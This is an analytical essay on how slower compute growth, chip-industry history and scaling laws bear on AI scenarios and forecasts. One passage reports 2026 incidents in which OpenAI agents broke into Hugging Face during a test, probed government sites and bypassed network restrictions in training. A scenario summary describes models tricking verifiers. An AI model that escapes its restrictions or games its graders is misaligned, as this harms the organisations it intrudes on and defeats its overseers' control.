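In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated how slower compute growth would affect the time horizons of AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant exponential rates.

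Their model has two parts. A system's time horizon depends on its training compute and on the quality of its algorithms, and algorithms improve because developers spend compute on research. The second part rules out a runaway process in which software improves itself ever faster without more compute. In simplified form, with every growth rate counted in doublings per year:

horizon growth = a × compute growth + b × algorithm growth

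algorithm growth = k × compute growth

Substituting the second line into the first gives:

horizon growth = (a + b × k) × compute growth

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its own compute, and estimated that AI models would reach one-month tasks, at 80% reliability, seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. They also ran experiments whose results fit the model, though they describe this evidence as limited.

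The same reasoning can convert the flat-spending figure into time. Fourfold annual growth means compute doubles twice a year, and Hobbs and colleagues find that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At 1.5-fold growth, compute doubles only 0.58 times a year, so task length would double about every 24 months. GO-Science cites METR's figure of 12 hours, at about 50% reliability, for February 2026. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings, or a little over two years at the old pace and between seven and eight years at the slower one.

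Recent data fit the model less well. The METR figures that GO-Science cites rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is one doubling about every three months. Compute per training run didn't accelerate to match. One possible explanation is that developers were rapidly increasing the compute used to train models to reason. Hobbs and colleagues report that this compute had been growing about tenfold a year from a low base, and that it would probably reach the limit of available training compute in 2026, after which it could grow only about fourfold a year. If this explains the acceleration, then the acceleration was temporary and the proportional relationship could return.

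If better algorithms caused the acceleration without needing more compute, the delay from slower compute growth would be much shorter than seven years. This makes *k* the most contested number in the model, and the studies that Hobbs and colleagues review reach different conclusions about it. One found that the most important recent innovations bring large gains in big systems but little or no benefit in small ones, which suggests that researchers need growing compute to discover them. Another concluded that limits on compute were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

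### Installed, trained and used

Compute growth can mean growth in the total compute installed worldwide, in the amount used in the largest training run, or in the amount a laboratory decides to use. These grow at different rates and get different results on Wack's test.

Installed compute has the most momentum. If the computing power sold each year grows 2.5-fold, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of installed compute. If buyers then held their spending flat while each dollar bought 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, installed compute would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, ignoring retired chips. Barring a crash or a war, installed compute is almost certain to grow substantially until about 2028.

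Compute for the largest training run can grow faster than total installed capacity only until the run's share of that capacity stops rising, which Epoch AI's estimates suggest could happen around 2029 or 2030. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that installed capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year and frontier training compute four- to fivefold, and that a single frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was under way. At those rates, the share roughly doubles every year. In 2024, Epoch AI guessed that by 2030 the leading US company might have a third of the country's AI data-centre capacity and put 80% of that into one run, or about 26% of the total. The share would rise from 2.5% to 26% by early 2029, or by about 2030 if runs also keep getting about 20% longer each year, as they have since 2010. These dates are rough because the two studies measure capacity differently.

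A laboratory can change how it uses its compute within days, as two developers showed in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

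In September OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had bypassed network restrictions during training on 20 September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

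These pauses did not result from a shortage of chips, power or money. OpenAI could have continued training but chose not to. Broadcom's shipments doubled in roughly the same months, so the supply of new compute kept growing while two of its largest users held back some of their work.

The pauses that had ended by October were too short to affect the trend much. At fivefold growth a year, a two-week delay leaves compute about 6% below trend. Chips would keep arriving during a longer pause. If a laboratory stopped for a year while its capacity grew 2.3-fold, it could restart with a run more than twice as large as the one it had postponed. A scenario can therefore have installed compute growing fast while progress at the frontier is slow and then suddenly jumps, without any technical obstacle. A scenario set with a single compute premise can't represent that combination.

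### The health department's baseline

When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning, it kept the framework but treated high AI capability as "a baseline assumption rather than a variable", according to the case study in GO-Science's report. The department argued that the strategic question for health and social care was how the UK would deploy, govern and capture value from advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. It then reinterpreted access, security, adoption and global cooperation for the health system. Access, for example, became the infrastructure and skills needed to deploy AI at scale.

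The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off because all three assume advanced capability, and extended each to test the system under more extreme conditions. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, AI companies and others to check whether the scenarios were credible and complete. The department's selection left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios in which progress slows after 2028.

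There is a reasonable case for this choice. Even in the slow scenarios, AI in 2030 is substantially better than in 2026, so advanced AI of some kind exists in all five. The faster scenarios put more strain on a health service, so a department with limited time may learn more from them. The faster scenarios also include some compute problems. In Transformation Economy, high energy prices and planning constraints limit the UK's own supply of compute, so the country has to buy more from European cloud providers.

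In Transformation Economy, though, high capability means AI that can do most of what a remote human worker does from 2029 onwards, partly because existing architectures have been scaled up. Some of the compute for that would come from data centres that nobody had started building or committed money to when the department made its choice. The premise passes Wack's test for 2027 but fails it for 2030. In its published account, the department justified the choice by relevance and gave no evidence that progress would continue.

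Slow Burn and Open Frontier contain hazards that the other three scenarios don't test in the same way. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 cuts credit and business investment in the UK, and many start-ups collapse. A hospital that bought diagnostic or record-keeping software from one of them would need a replacement at short notice. In Open Frontier, scarce compute limits the use of the leading systems and pushes organisations towards cheaper open-weight models, while serious misuse spreads. A hospital would then have to run those models safely itself or find a supplier that could.

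Staffing is the decision most exposed to a wrong baseline. Someone who enters medical school in 2026 won't become a consultant until at least the late 2030s. If the department trained fewer doctors because it expected AI to take over part of their work, and compute growth then slowed, it couldn't make up the shortfall for a decade or more. Testing such decisions against even one slow-growth scenario would have added little work to the exercise.

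## The chip industry's roadmaps and the end of Dennard scaling

Chipmakers have planned around exponential growth since the 1960s, so their history shows how an assumption about compute growth can hold or fail over decades. Two trends lay behind that growth, and people often call both Moore's law. The trend in the physics of transistors, the tiny electrical switches in chips, failed in the mid-2000s, while the trend in the cost of chips continued.

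### Moore's observation and Dennard's rules

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package but also makes a defect more likely, so at any given time there is a number that minimizes the cost per component. Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) put that number at about 50 and estimated that it was doubling every year, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He extrapolated from only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

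In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed much of the growth since then to denser packing rather than larger chips. Printed lines had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. He now expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade (quoted in WikiChip). This two-year doubling is the usual form of Moore's law, which does not cover speed or heat.

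Rules for speed and heat came from Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. They showed how to shrink a MOSFET, the kind of transistor in nearly all digital chips, without changing how it behaves. The designer divides every length by a factor κ, divides the voltages by κ too, and multiplies by κ the concentration of impurities that control how the silicon conducts. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same. Charge moves at the same speed as before, and the total current falls by κ because the transistor is narrower. The other results follow:

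| Quantity | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | area ÷ insulator thickness | 1/κ² ÷ 1/κ = 1/κ |
| Switching delay | capacitance × voltage ÷ current | 1/κ × 1/κ ÷ 1/κ = 1/κ |
| Power per transistor | voltage × current | 1/κ × 1/κ = 1/κ² |
| Area per transistor | length × width | 1/κ × 1/κ = 1/κ² |
| Power per unit of area | power ÷ area | 1/κ² ÷ 1/κ² = 1 |

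With a scaling factor κ of about 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, runs 1.4 times as fast and gives off no more heat. Dennard and colleagues built transistors in two sizes that differed by a factor of five, and the measurements from the two sizes matched closely after rescaling the voltages and currents.

### Why voltages stopped falling

Dennard and colleagues also identified the weak point in their rules. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold, but some current leaks through below the threshold because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. How quickly this leakage falls as the voltage drops depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't make it fall faster.

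Designers had to lower the threshold voltage along with the supply voltage to keep transistors from switching too slowly, but leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. According to figures in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), lowering the threshold by 0.1 volts raises leakage about tenfold in a hot chip, so lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 volts would raise leakage about a hundredfold.

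*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) used processor data to show that supply voltage fell in line with the smallest feature size from the mid-1990s, to about 1.3 volts at the 130-nanometre generation of around 2001, and barely fell after that. High-performance chips of the 90-nanometre generation, from 2004, still needed 1 to 1.2 volts. If the old relationship had held, the 22-nanometre chips of 2012 would have run on 0.22 volts.

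Manufacturers could have built chips with lower voltages, but doing so would no longer have saved power at a given speed. Horowitz and colleagues reported that a chip uses the least power for a given speed when leakage is about 30% of the power spent on switching. Beyond that point, lowering the threshold voltage adds more leakage power than the lower supply voltage saves in switching power.

Dennard, Cai and Kumar reworked the 1974 rules for a constant voltage. Power per transistor then stays the same instead of falling by a factor of κ², so power per unit of area rises by κ², or fourfold in two generations. Chips had little room for this increase because power density had already risen 30-fold, even while voltages were falling. Part of that rise came from designers doubling clock frequency (processing cycles per second) with each generation, although Dennard's rules allowed only a 1.4-fold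 increase.

### From faster processors to more of them

Manufacturers could still make transistors smaller, partly because they adopted new gate materials that reduced a different kind of leakage. Transistor counts kept growing after voltages stalled, so The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) goes too far in arguing that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard's rules. It reasons that a chip with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. Manufacturers did need some way to limit heat, but Dennard's rules were only the most convenient of several possible ways.

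The alternative was to stop raising clock speeds and put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Horowitz and colleagues explained that this saves power because two units running at half speed can do the work of one at full speed, and slower circuits can use a lower voltage. The saving depends on work that can be divided among the cores. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

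The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) described power as the limit on single processors and projected that the power used by the whole chip would also limit multicore chips within a few years. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the parts of a chip that have to stay switched off to keep its power use within limits.

An accelerator, a chip designed for a narrow class of calculations, does more computation within the same power budget because it uses less energy on overhead such as fetching instructions. Graphics chips were already accelerators, and they suit neural networks well because most of the work consists of multiplications that can run in parallel. Nvidia's 2016 P100 accelerator had 15 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres and used about 250 watts, according to the press article *Looking to the Future*.

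### How a forecast became a timetable

A chipmaker can't move to smaller transistors on its own. It needs finer printing machines, new materials and test equipment from other companies, which have to start work years ahead and would lose money if the rest of the industry were late. The US Semiconductor Industry Association published its first roadmap in 1993 to coordinate this work. In April 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) followed, with a full revision every two years from 1999.

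Working groups from chipmakers, suppliers, universities and government laboratories wrote the tables, which covered the next 15 years. For each year they listed what the industry would need, such as line widths, wiring layers and cost per pin, along with possible solutions and the dates by which they had to be ready. A supplier could look up 2010, see 45-nanometre lines for memory chips, and plan its research backwards from that date.

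The roadmap's tables recorded a trend, but they also gave each company a reason to keep up with it, and companies tried to beat the dates. The 1999 edition scheduled 130-nanometre chips for 2002 and 100-nanometre chips for 2005. According to Semiconductor Digest, the industry reached 130 nanometres a year early, and the 2001 edition moved the 100-nanometre date up to 2003.

The chip industry's roadmap worked best while progress could be tracked by a single measure, line width. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, memory makers cut line widths by 30% every three years, and the rest of the industry followed. The 2005 edition stopped relying on one measure because processors and flash memory had begun to advance at different rates. By the 2010s, phones and connected devices were creating demands that chip-level tables didn't capture, and few companies still made the most advanced chips. The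 organisers rebuilt the roadmap around whole systems as ITRS 2.0, its last edition. The engineering association IEEE began a successor, the IRDS, in 2016. Its first white paper (IRDS, 2016) projected that line widths would stop shrinking around 2024 and that manufacturers would then stack circuits in layers.

### Clock speeds that never arrived

The 1999 edition projected processor clocks of 4.15 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles per second) for 2005, according to Design & Reuse (2001). Later editions projected much higher clock speeds. The table shows projections from the 2001 edition, as presented by Kahng (2002), and from the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Executive Summary* (2005).

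| Projected clock speed (GHz) | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 edition | 6.7 | 11.5 | 19.3 | 28.8 | – |
| 2005 edition | 9.3 | 15.1 | 23.0 | 39.7 | 73.1 |

The fastest desktop processors ran at just under 4 GHz in 2005 and a little over 5 GHz in 2020. The projected clock speed for 2020 was about 14 times the actual one.

The 2005 edition is the more surprising of the two, because the working groups raised their clock-speed figures after voltages had already stalled. They calculated these figures from the transistor alone, assuming that its switching delay would keep shrinking by 14.7% a year and that a clock cycle would last 12 such delays, which gives growth of 17.2% a year. A single transistor might have sped up that quickly, but a chip full of them would have been too hot to use. The 2007 edition cut long-range growth to about 8% a year, partly to keep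 chips within 200 watts, and by 2013 the figure was 4%.

The roadmap's projections of transistor counts were much more accurate. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) projected that a large new processor in 2016 would have 17.7 billion transistors on 620 square millimetres. Nvidia's P100, a different kind of chip but almost the same size, had 15 billion.

### A component can fail while the headline continues

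A graph of transistors per chip shows no break in the mid-2000s, but a graph of computation per unit of energy would show one. The energy of one switching operation is roughly proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage. Under Dennard's rules it falls by a factor of κ³, or about 2.8, per generation. At constant voltage it falls only by a factor of κ, or about 1.4. The number of transistors would double each generation in both cases. Over five generations, however, the number of switching operations a chip could perform on a fixed power budget would rise about 180-fold in the first case and less than sixfold in the second, before any savings from better design.

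Growth in training compute also comes from both larger budgets and cheaper chips. If chips stopped getting cheaper, developers could keep training compute on trend by raising their budgets 5.2-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, but after four years they would be spending almost five times as much as they would have otherwise. A scenario that simply assumes continued compute growth could describe either situation, but a nervous lender could end the growth much more easily if it depended on budgets alone.

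The comparison with AI is weaker in two respects. First, falling voltages and shrinking transistors depended on different things, so transistors could keep shrinking after voltages stopped falling. The inputs to AI are more closely linked, because budgets pay for both the chips and the experiments that improve algorithms, and investors set budgets partly by results. A failure in one input is therefore more likely to spread to the others. Second, engineers could calculate a chip's speed and power from its parts. AI researchers have only fitted curves to connect compute with what a model can do, so they may find it harder to tell which input has failed.

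### A trend can hold because companies expect it to

The roadmap's dates helped companies coordinate their investments, which probably made Moore's law steadier than it would otherwise have been. The working groups used the same process to project clock speeds, but those projections were wrong because coordination could speed up physically possible improvements but could not stop current leaking from transistors.

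Transistor density also kept growing after the ITRS ended. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, about four times the density of the P100. Density therefore doubled every three years, which is slower than the two years of Moore's law but equal to the rate for processors in the 2005 ITRS. This doesn't show that coordination was unnecessary, because the remaining companies may have coordinated through private contracts instead.

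AI has a looser version of the same arrangement. Cloud companies and power suppliers build for the demand they expect from AI developers, who plan models around the data centres they expect to have. If enough of these companies lost confidence at once, compute growth could slow even without a technical obstacle.

The ITRS, however, was public, covered 15 years and set targets for things engineers knew how to measure. AI developers keep much of their planning secret, and nobody can give suppliers a specification for a model that reliably completes month-long tasks. Shared expectations can therefore support the compute premise, but they support the scaling premise much less, because agreement among companies doesn't make a larger model better.

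### A broken trend can change direction

Computing continued to improve after clock speeds levelled off, but the gains went to different users. A business that in 2003 expected faster processors to speed up a slow program would have been disappointed if the program couldn't be split among cores, while researchers training neural networks did far better. The growth in AI compute that scenario writers now assume depends on accelerators, which became more important once ordinary processors stopped getting much faster.

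Something similar could happen if current AI methods stalled. Researchers might switch to different methods, and the resulting systems might be good at different tasks and need different amounts of compute. None of the five UK scenarios includes that outcome.

Chip designers had advantages that AI researchers may lack. They knew about the limit long before it mattered. Dennard and colleagues described the leakage problem in 1974, and a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi discussed it at length, as the forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* points out. Parallel and specialised designs already existed, and engineers could calculate their energy savings. AI researchers don't know where the limit of current methods lies, if there is one, or whether any alternative would get past it. Redirection isn't guaranteed in other technologies either, as the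 OECD's comparison with passenger aircraft illustrates.

About 12 years passed between the 90-nanometre chips of 2004 and the P100, partly because new chips require new designs, factories and software. A change in AI training methods might take only months if the new method needed the same kind of arithmetic and could run on accelerators that developers already own. If it needed different hardware, a scenario set in 2030 could show a stall even though the eventual successor was already in development.

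## Diminishing returns and plateaus

The curves that researchers fit to past training runs show that each further improvement takes far more compute than the one before, but they don't show where the gains from scaling will end. Diminishing returns have been part of the scaling laws from the start, though commentators often take them as a sign that AI progress is stalling.

### The formula

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For each token in a large body of text, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token based on the text before it. The loss is the average of these values. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 13.5%.

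Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that if a developer divides compute well between model size and data, the loss follows a simple formula:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

In this power law, the loss is (C/C₀)^(−0.05), where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP that depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times the compute.

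Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss, so the 11% applies to all of it. No model could predict text perfectly, though, and they noted that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Later formulas often include a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, gives the law as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L∞ is the floor. More compute then reduces only the part above the floor, which researchers call the reducible loss. The table compares Kaplan's formula with an invented case that has a floor of 1.2 and gains just as much from the first tenfold step.

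| Compute | Loss, no floor | Average probability of the right token, no floor | Loss, floor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.00 | 13.5% | 2.00 |
| 10× | 1.78 | 16.8% | 1.78 |
| 100× | 1.59 | 20.4% | 1.62 |
| 1,000× | 1.42 | 24.3% | 1.51 |

After a hundredfold increase, the two losses differ by only 2%, so researchers would struggle to tell the curves apart using runs that span that range. The exponent can also vary between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem.

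Under Kaplan's formula, returns diminish but never reach zero. At ten times the compute, an extra FLOP lowers the loss about an eleventh as much. But if compute grows fivefold a year, the loss still falls by about 8% a year, and at the 1.5-fold growth that flat spending would allow, it falls by 2% a year. A developer could therefore see steady progress despite steeply diminishing returns, as long as somebody keeps paying for exponential growth in compute.

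### What changed in 2022

Kaplan's results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should each grow about 3.2 times for the same increase in compute. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier flagship models such as GPT-3 were trained on only one or two.

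Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters but was trained on four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tests.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues later traced the disagreement to three technical choices: how to count the compute in a model's last layer, how long to warm up at the start of training, and whether to retune the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) for each model size. After correcting these, they reproduced the 2022 result with Kaplan's kind of experiment.

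For two years, a mistake in the training recipe led developers to build models that performed well below what their compute allowed. A disappointing large model can have the same explanation, so it doesn't prove that scaling has failed.

The 2022 rule also made text a tighter constraint. It called for ten times as much text for a hundredfold increase in compute, compared with about 3.5 times under Kaplan's rule. The replication study *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites a finding that better data lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters, which would ease the constraint somewhat.

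Better algorithms act like extra compute on the same scaling curve. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, report an optimizer that saves up to 40% of compute compared with the usual one. With Kaplan's exponent, 1.4 times the compute lowers the loss by 1.7%. The saving grew with model size in their tests, but their largest model had 2.6 billion parameters, so the saving may not hold at frontier scale.

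### Four things that people call a plateau

The word "plateau" can refer to several different events, and only one of them contradicts the scaling law.

In the strictest sense, a plateau occurs when the loss stops falling, so that a larger model predicts text no better than a smaller one. The model might have reached the lowest possible loss, or the laboratory might have run out of new text and started repeating old material. The laboratory's researchers would know within weeks, but outsiders might not find out for a long time.

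Alternatively, the loss may keep falling while the model gets no more useful, a possibility Hobbs and colleagues raise in the annex to their OECD scenarios. The loss averages over every token, so it can fall because the model guesses routine phrases slightly better. No formula connects loss to the ability to run a company's accounts. Customers would probably notice that the model had stopped getting more useful before researchers did.

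Progress can also slow because inputs stop growing, even if the scaling curve still holds. It wouldn't stop altogether, because algorithms would keep improving. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. With Kaplan's exponent, that alone would lower the loss by about 5% a year, compared with about 12% if compute also grew fivefold each year. Slower compute growth might slow algorithmic progress too, so 5% is probably an upper estimate.

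Finally, scores on a test level off as models approach its ceiling, whether or not the models are still improving. BIG-Bench Hard consists of reasoning problems chosen because language models had done badly on them, and models have since reached its ceiling. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest tier, and Epoch AI had declared that tier saturated.

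### The dispute over GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In late 2024 and 2025, people in the industry argued over whether pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Hobbs and colleagues review both sides. Accounts from people involved in GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, suggested that adding parameters, data and compute had improved the model less than before. On LMArena, where users compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, GPT-4.5 did no better than an updated GPT-4o, though it cost $150 per million output tokens and GPT-4o cost $10. Users didn't prefer GPT-5 to the older models either.

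Evidence against a plateau came from harder tests. GPT-5 correctly answered 99.6% of questions from a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. It had an 80% success rate on coding tasks that take a person 26 minutes, while GPT-4o reached that rate on tasks of about 2 minutes. Experts consulted by the OECD suggested that many users wouldn't notice such gains because they don't use AI for advanced mathematics or complex code. Some users also disliked GPT-5's cooler tone.

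Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-5 was a clean test of the scaling law. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's training compute, and the model may not have been much larger than GPT-4o, since its price per output token is the same. Reinforcement learning for reasoning also explains part of its gains. GPT-4.5 is the better test, but the law didn't predict a dramatic improvement. Each of OpenAI's earlier generations used about 100 times the compute of the last, which cuts the loss by about 21% with Kaplan's exponent. If GPT-4.5 was a smaller step, as its name suggests, a modest gain is consistent with the law. GPT-4.5 also showed that a modest gain can be hard to sell at fifteen times GPT-4o's price per output token, which is a problem for investors even if the scaling law holds.

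The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* concluded that new approaches were overcoming the apparent limits to scaling and that reliability remained a key challenge.

### Measurements since then

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*. That is about 10 points a year before GPT-5 and about 16 a year after it. Even if gains from pretraining slowed in 2025, the best systems as a whole didn't plateau.

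The index doesn't measure returns to scale, because it can't separate the effects of larger training runs, better algorithms and longer reasoning. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, from 2025. Later gains may have come from larger undisclosed runs or from better training methods.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the length of tasks that AI models complete with 50% success had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR then found that some of its modelling assumptions had inflated the figures for recent models, and in March it cut those figures by up to 20%.

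The larger difficulty is that METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. METR's chart therefore couldn't have shown whether progress on long tasks stopped or sped up over the summer of 2026.

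### The case for scepticism in late 2026

Sceptics can now make a better argument by pointing to uneven progress than to flat benchmark scores. Scores can rise quickly while performance on messier work improves much less, because developers train models on tasks with answers a computer can check, and most tests consist of similar tasks. Hobbs and colleagues also report that gains from reasoning training seem to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from pretraining.

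Some evidence from real work fits this account. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

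Others expect the inputs to run short. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute.

The evidence on real work is thin. Kirgis and colleagues report two case studies, and firms may need years to turn more code into products that people want. Still, this evidence makes it more plausible that usefulness will plateau while test scores keep rising than that the loss will plateau. Ord's view is about a slowdown that hasn't started, and nobody can test it before 2027.

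### Slow worlds in four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues give their scenarios numbers by estimating AI's time horizon in mid-2030, at 50% success, for several kinds of task.

| Task | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Challenging mathematics | 3 hours | 17 days | over 1 month |
| Using a computer | 3 minutes | 3 hours | over 1 month |
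| Navigating websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Driving without human help | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |

The paper's days are 24 hours long. In the paper, a month is 43,830 minutes, and eight doublings from the software baseline of 137 minutes come to 24 days only if a day has 24 hours. "2 days" therefore means about 48 hours of work, more than a normal working week.

In the Progress Stalls scenario, none of the OECD's nine capability indicators changes noticeably from its 2025 level. AI systems still lose track during long tasks, and people have to supply detailed prompts and check the results. Businesses keep adopting existing AI systems, much as air travel kept growing after aircraft speeds levelled off. In the Progress Slows scenario, four indicators (language, social interaction, problem solving and critical thinking) rise by one level on a five-level scale, and AI becomes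 a useful assistant for well-defined tasks.

Hobbs and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that progress will stall completely. Some new algorithms will probably appear within five years, and scaling should bring small improvements even if its returns are disappointing. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios.

In Plateau, a scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), progress stalls. Developers use up the good text on the internet and turn to trial-and-error training, in which software called a verifier scores each attempt. But every field needs its own verifier, and the models learn to trick the verifiers instead of mastering the tasks. Meanwhile, researchers compress the best models until they run on phones and laptops. In the ending called A Bright Winter, AI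 keeps spreading through daily life even though the most capable models have barely improved.

The story combines several plateaus. Running out of text limits how far the loss can fall, models score well by gaming verifiers without gaining skill, and a shortage of money stops inputs from growing. In the story, that shortage keeps companies from training larger models by late 2026, but actual spending on AI infrastructure was still rising then.

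The 2023 UK scenario, AI Disappoints, is less specific. In GO-Science's summary, by 2030 capabilities have improved "somewhat since the early 2020s" but more slowly than many people expected, and investors are looking for the next big development. The summary gives no measurable ceiling on capabilities, so a planner can't tell whether the scenario is still possible or, if it isn't, exactly when events ruled it out.

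### Progress Stalls against events

The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario includes a figure that can be checked. In it, AI systems in 2030 complete 4-hour software tasks with 50% success. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the same month as the OECD paper, reached about 12 hours on METR's measure. Even if the March correction still had to be applied and lowered that figure by the full 20%, it would be more than twice the OECD's ceiling for 2030.

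The baseline accounts for part of the error. Hobbs and colleagues assumed that AI would plateau at double the current horizon, which they took to be 137 minutes, although elsewhere in the paper they put GPT-5 at 217 minutes. Doubling 217 would have given about 7 hours, which Opus 4.6 also exceeded. A change in METR's test doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-5's horizon on the newer set of tasks is almost the same, at 214 minutes. The paper used evidence up to October 2025, and the horizon roughly tripled between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

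The faster scenarios were also too slow. Even in Progress Continues, where the time horizon on software tasks doubles every seven months, it doesn't reach 12 hours, roughly Opus 4.6's level, until about spring 2027. Progress Slows reaches 48 hours in 2030, only two doublings above Opus 4.6.

This tests only one row of the table. METR's software tasks are well specified and have a clear measure of success, and a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. The OECD's figures for using a computer or driving may have held up better. The results also don't rule out a stall. But if progress stopped tomorrow, AI would still be well above the level in the scenario, so a ministry that tested its plans against 4-hour software tasks would be preparing for AI less capable than today's systems.

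### What a slowdown scenario needs now

Applying the OECD's rule to newer data means doubling Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of at least 16 hours. The result, at least 32 hours, is much closer to the old Progress Slows scenario than to the old Progress Stalls. A slowdown that starts in 2027 would leave businesses with systems that can often finish a week's software work, and prices would probably keep falling as developers compress the models. Most of the effects on jobs and public services would then come from adoption, which could continue for years after the most advanced models stopped improving.

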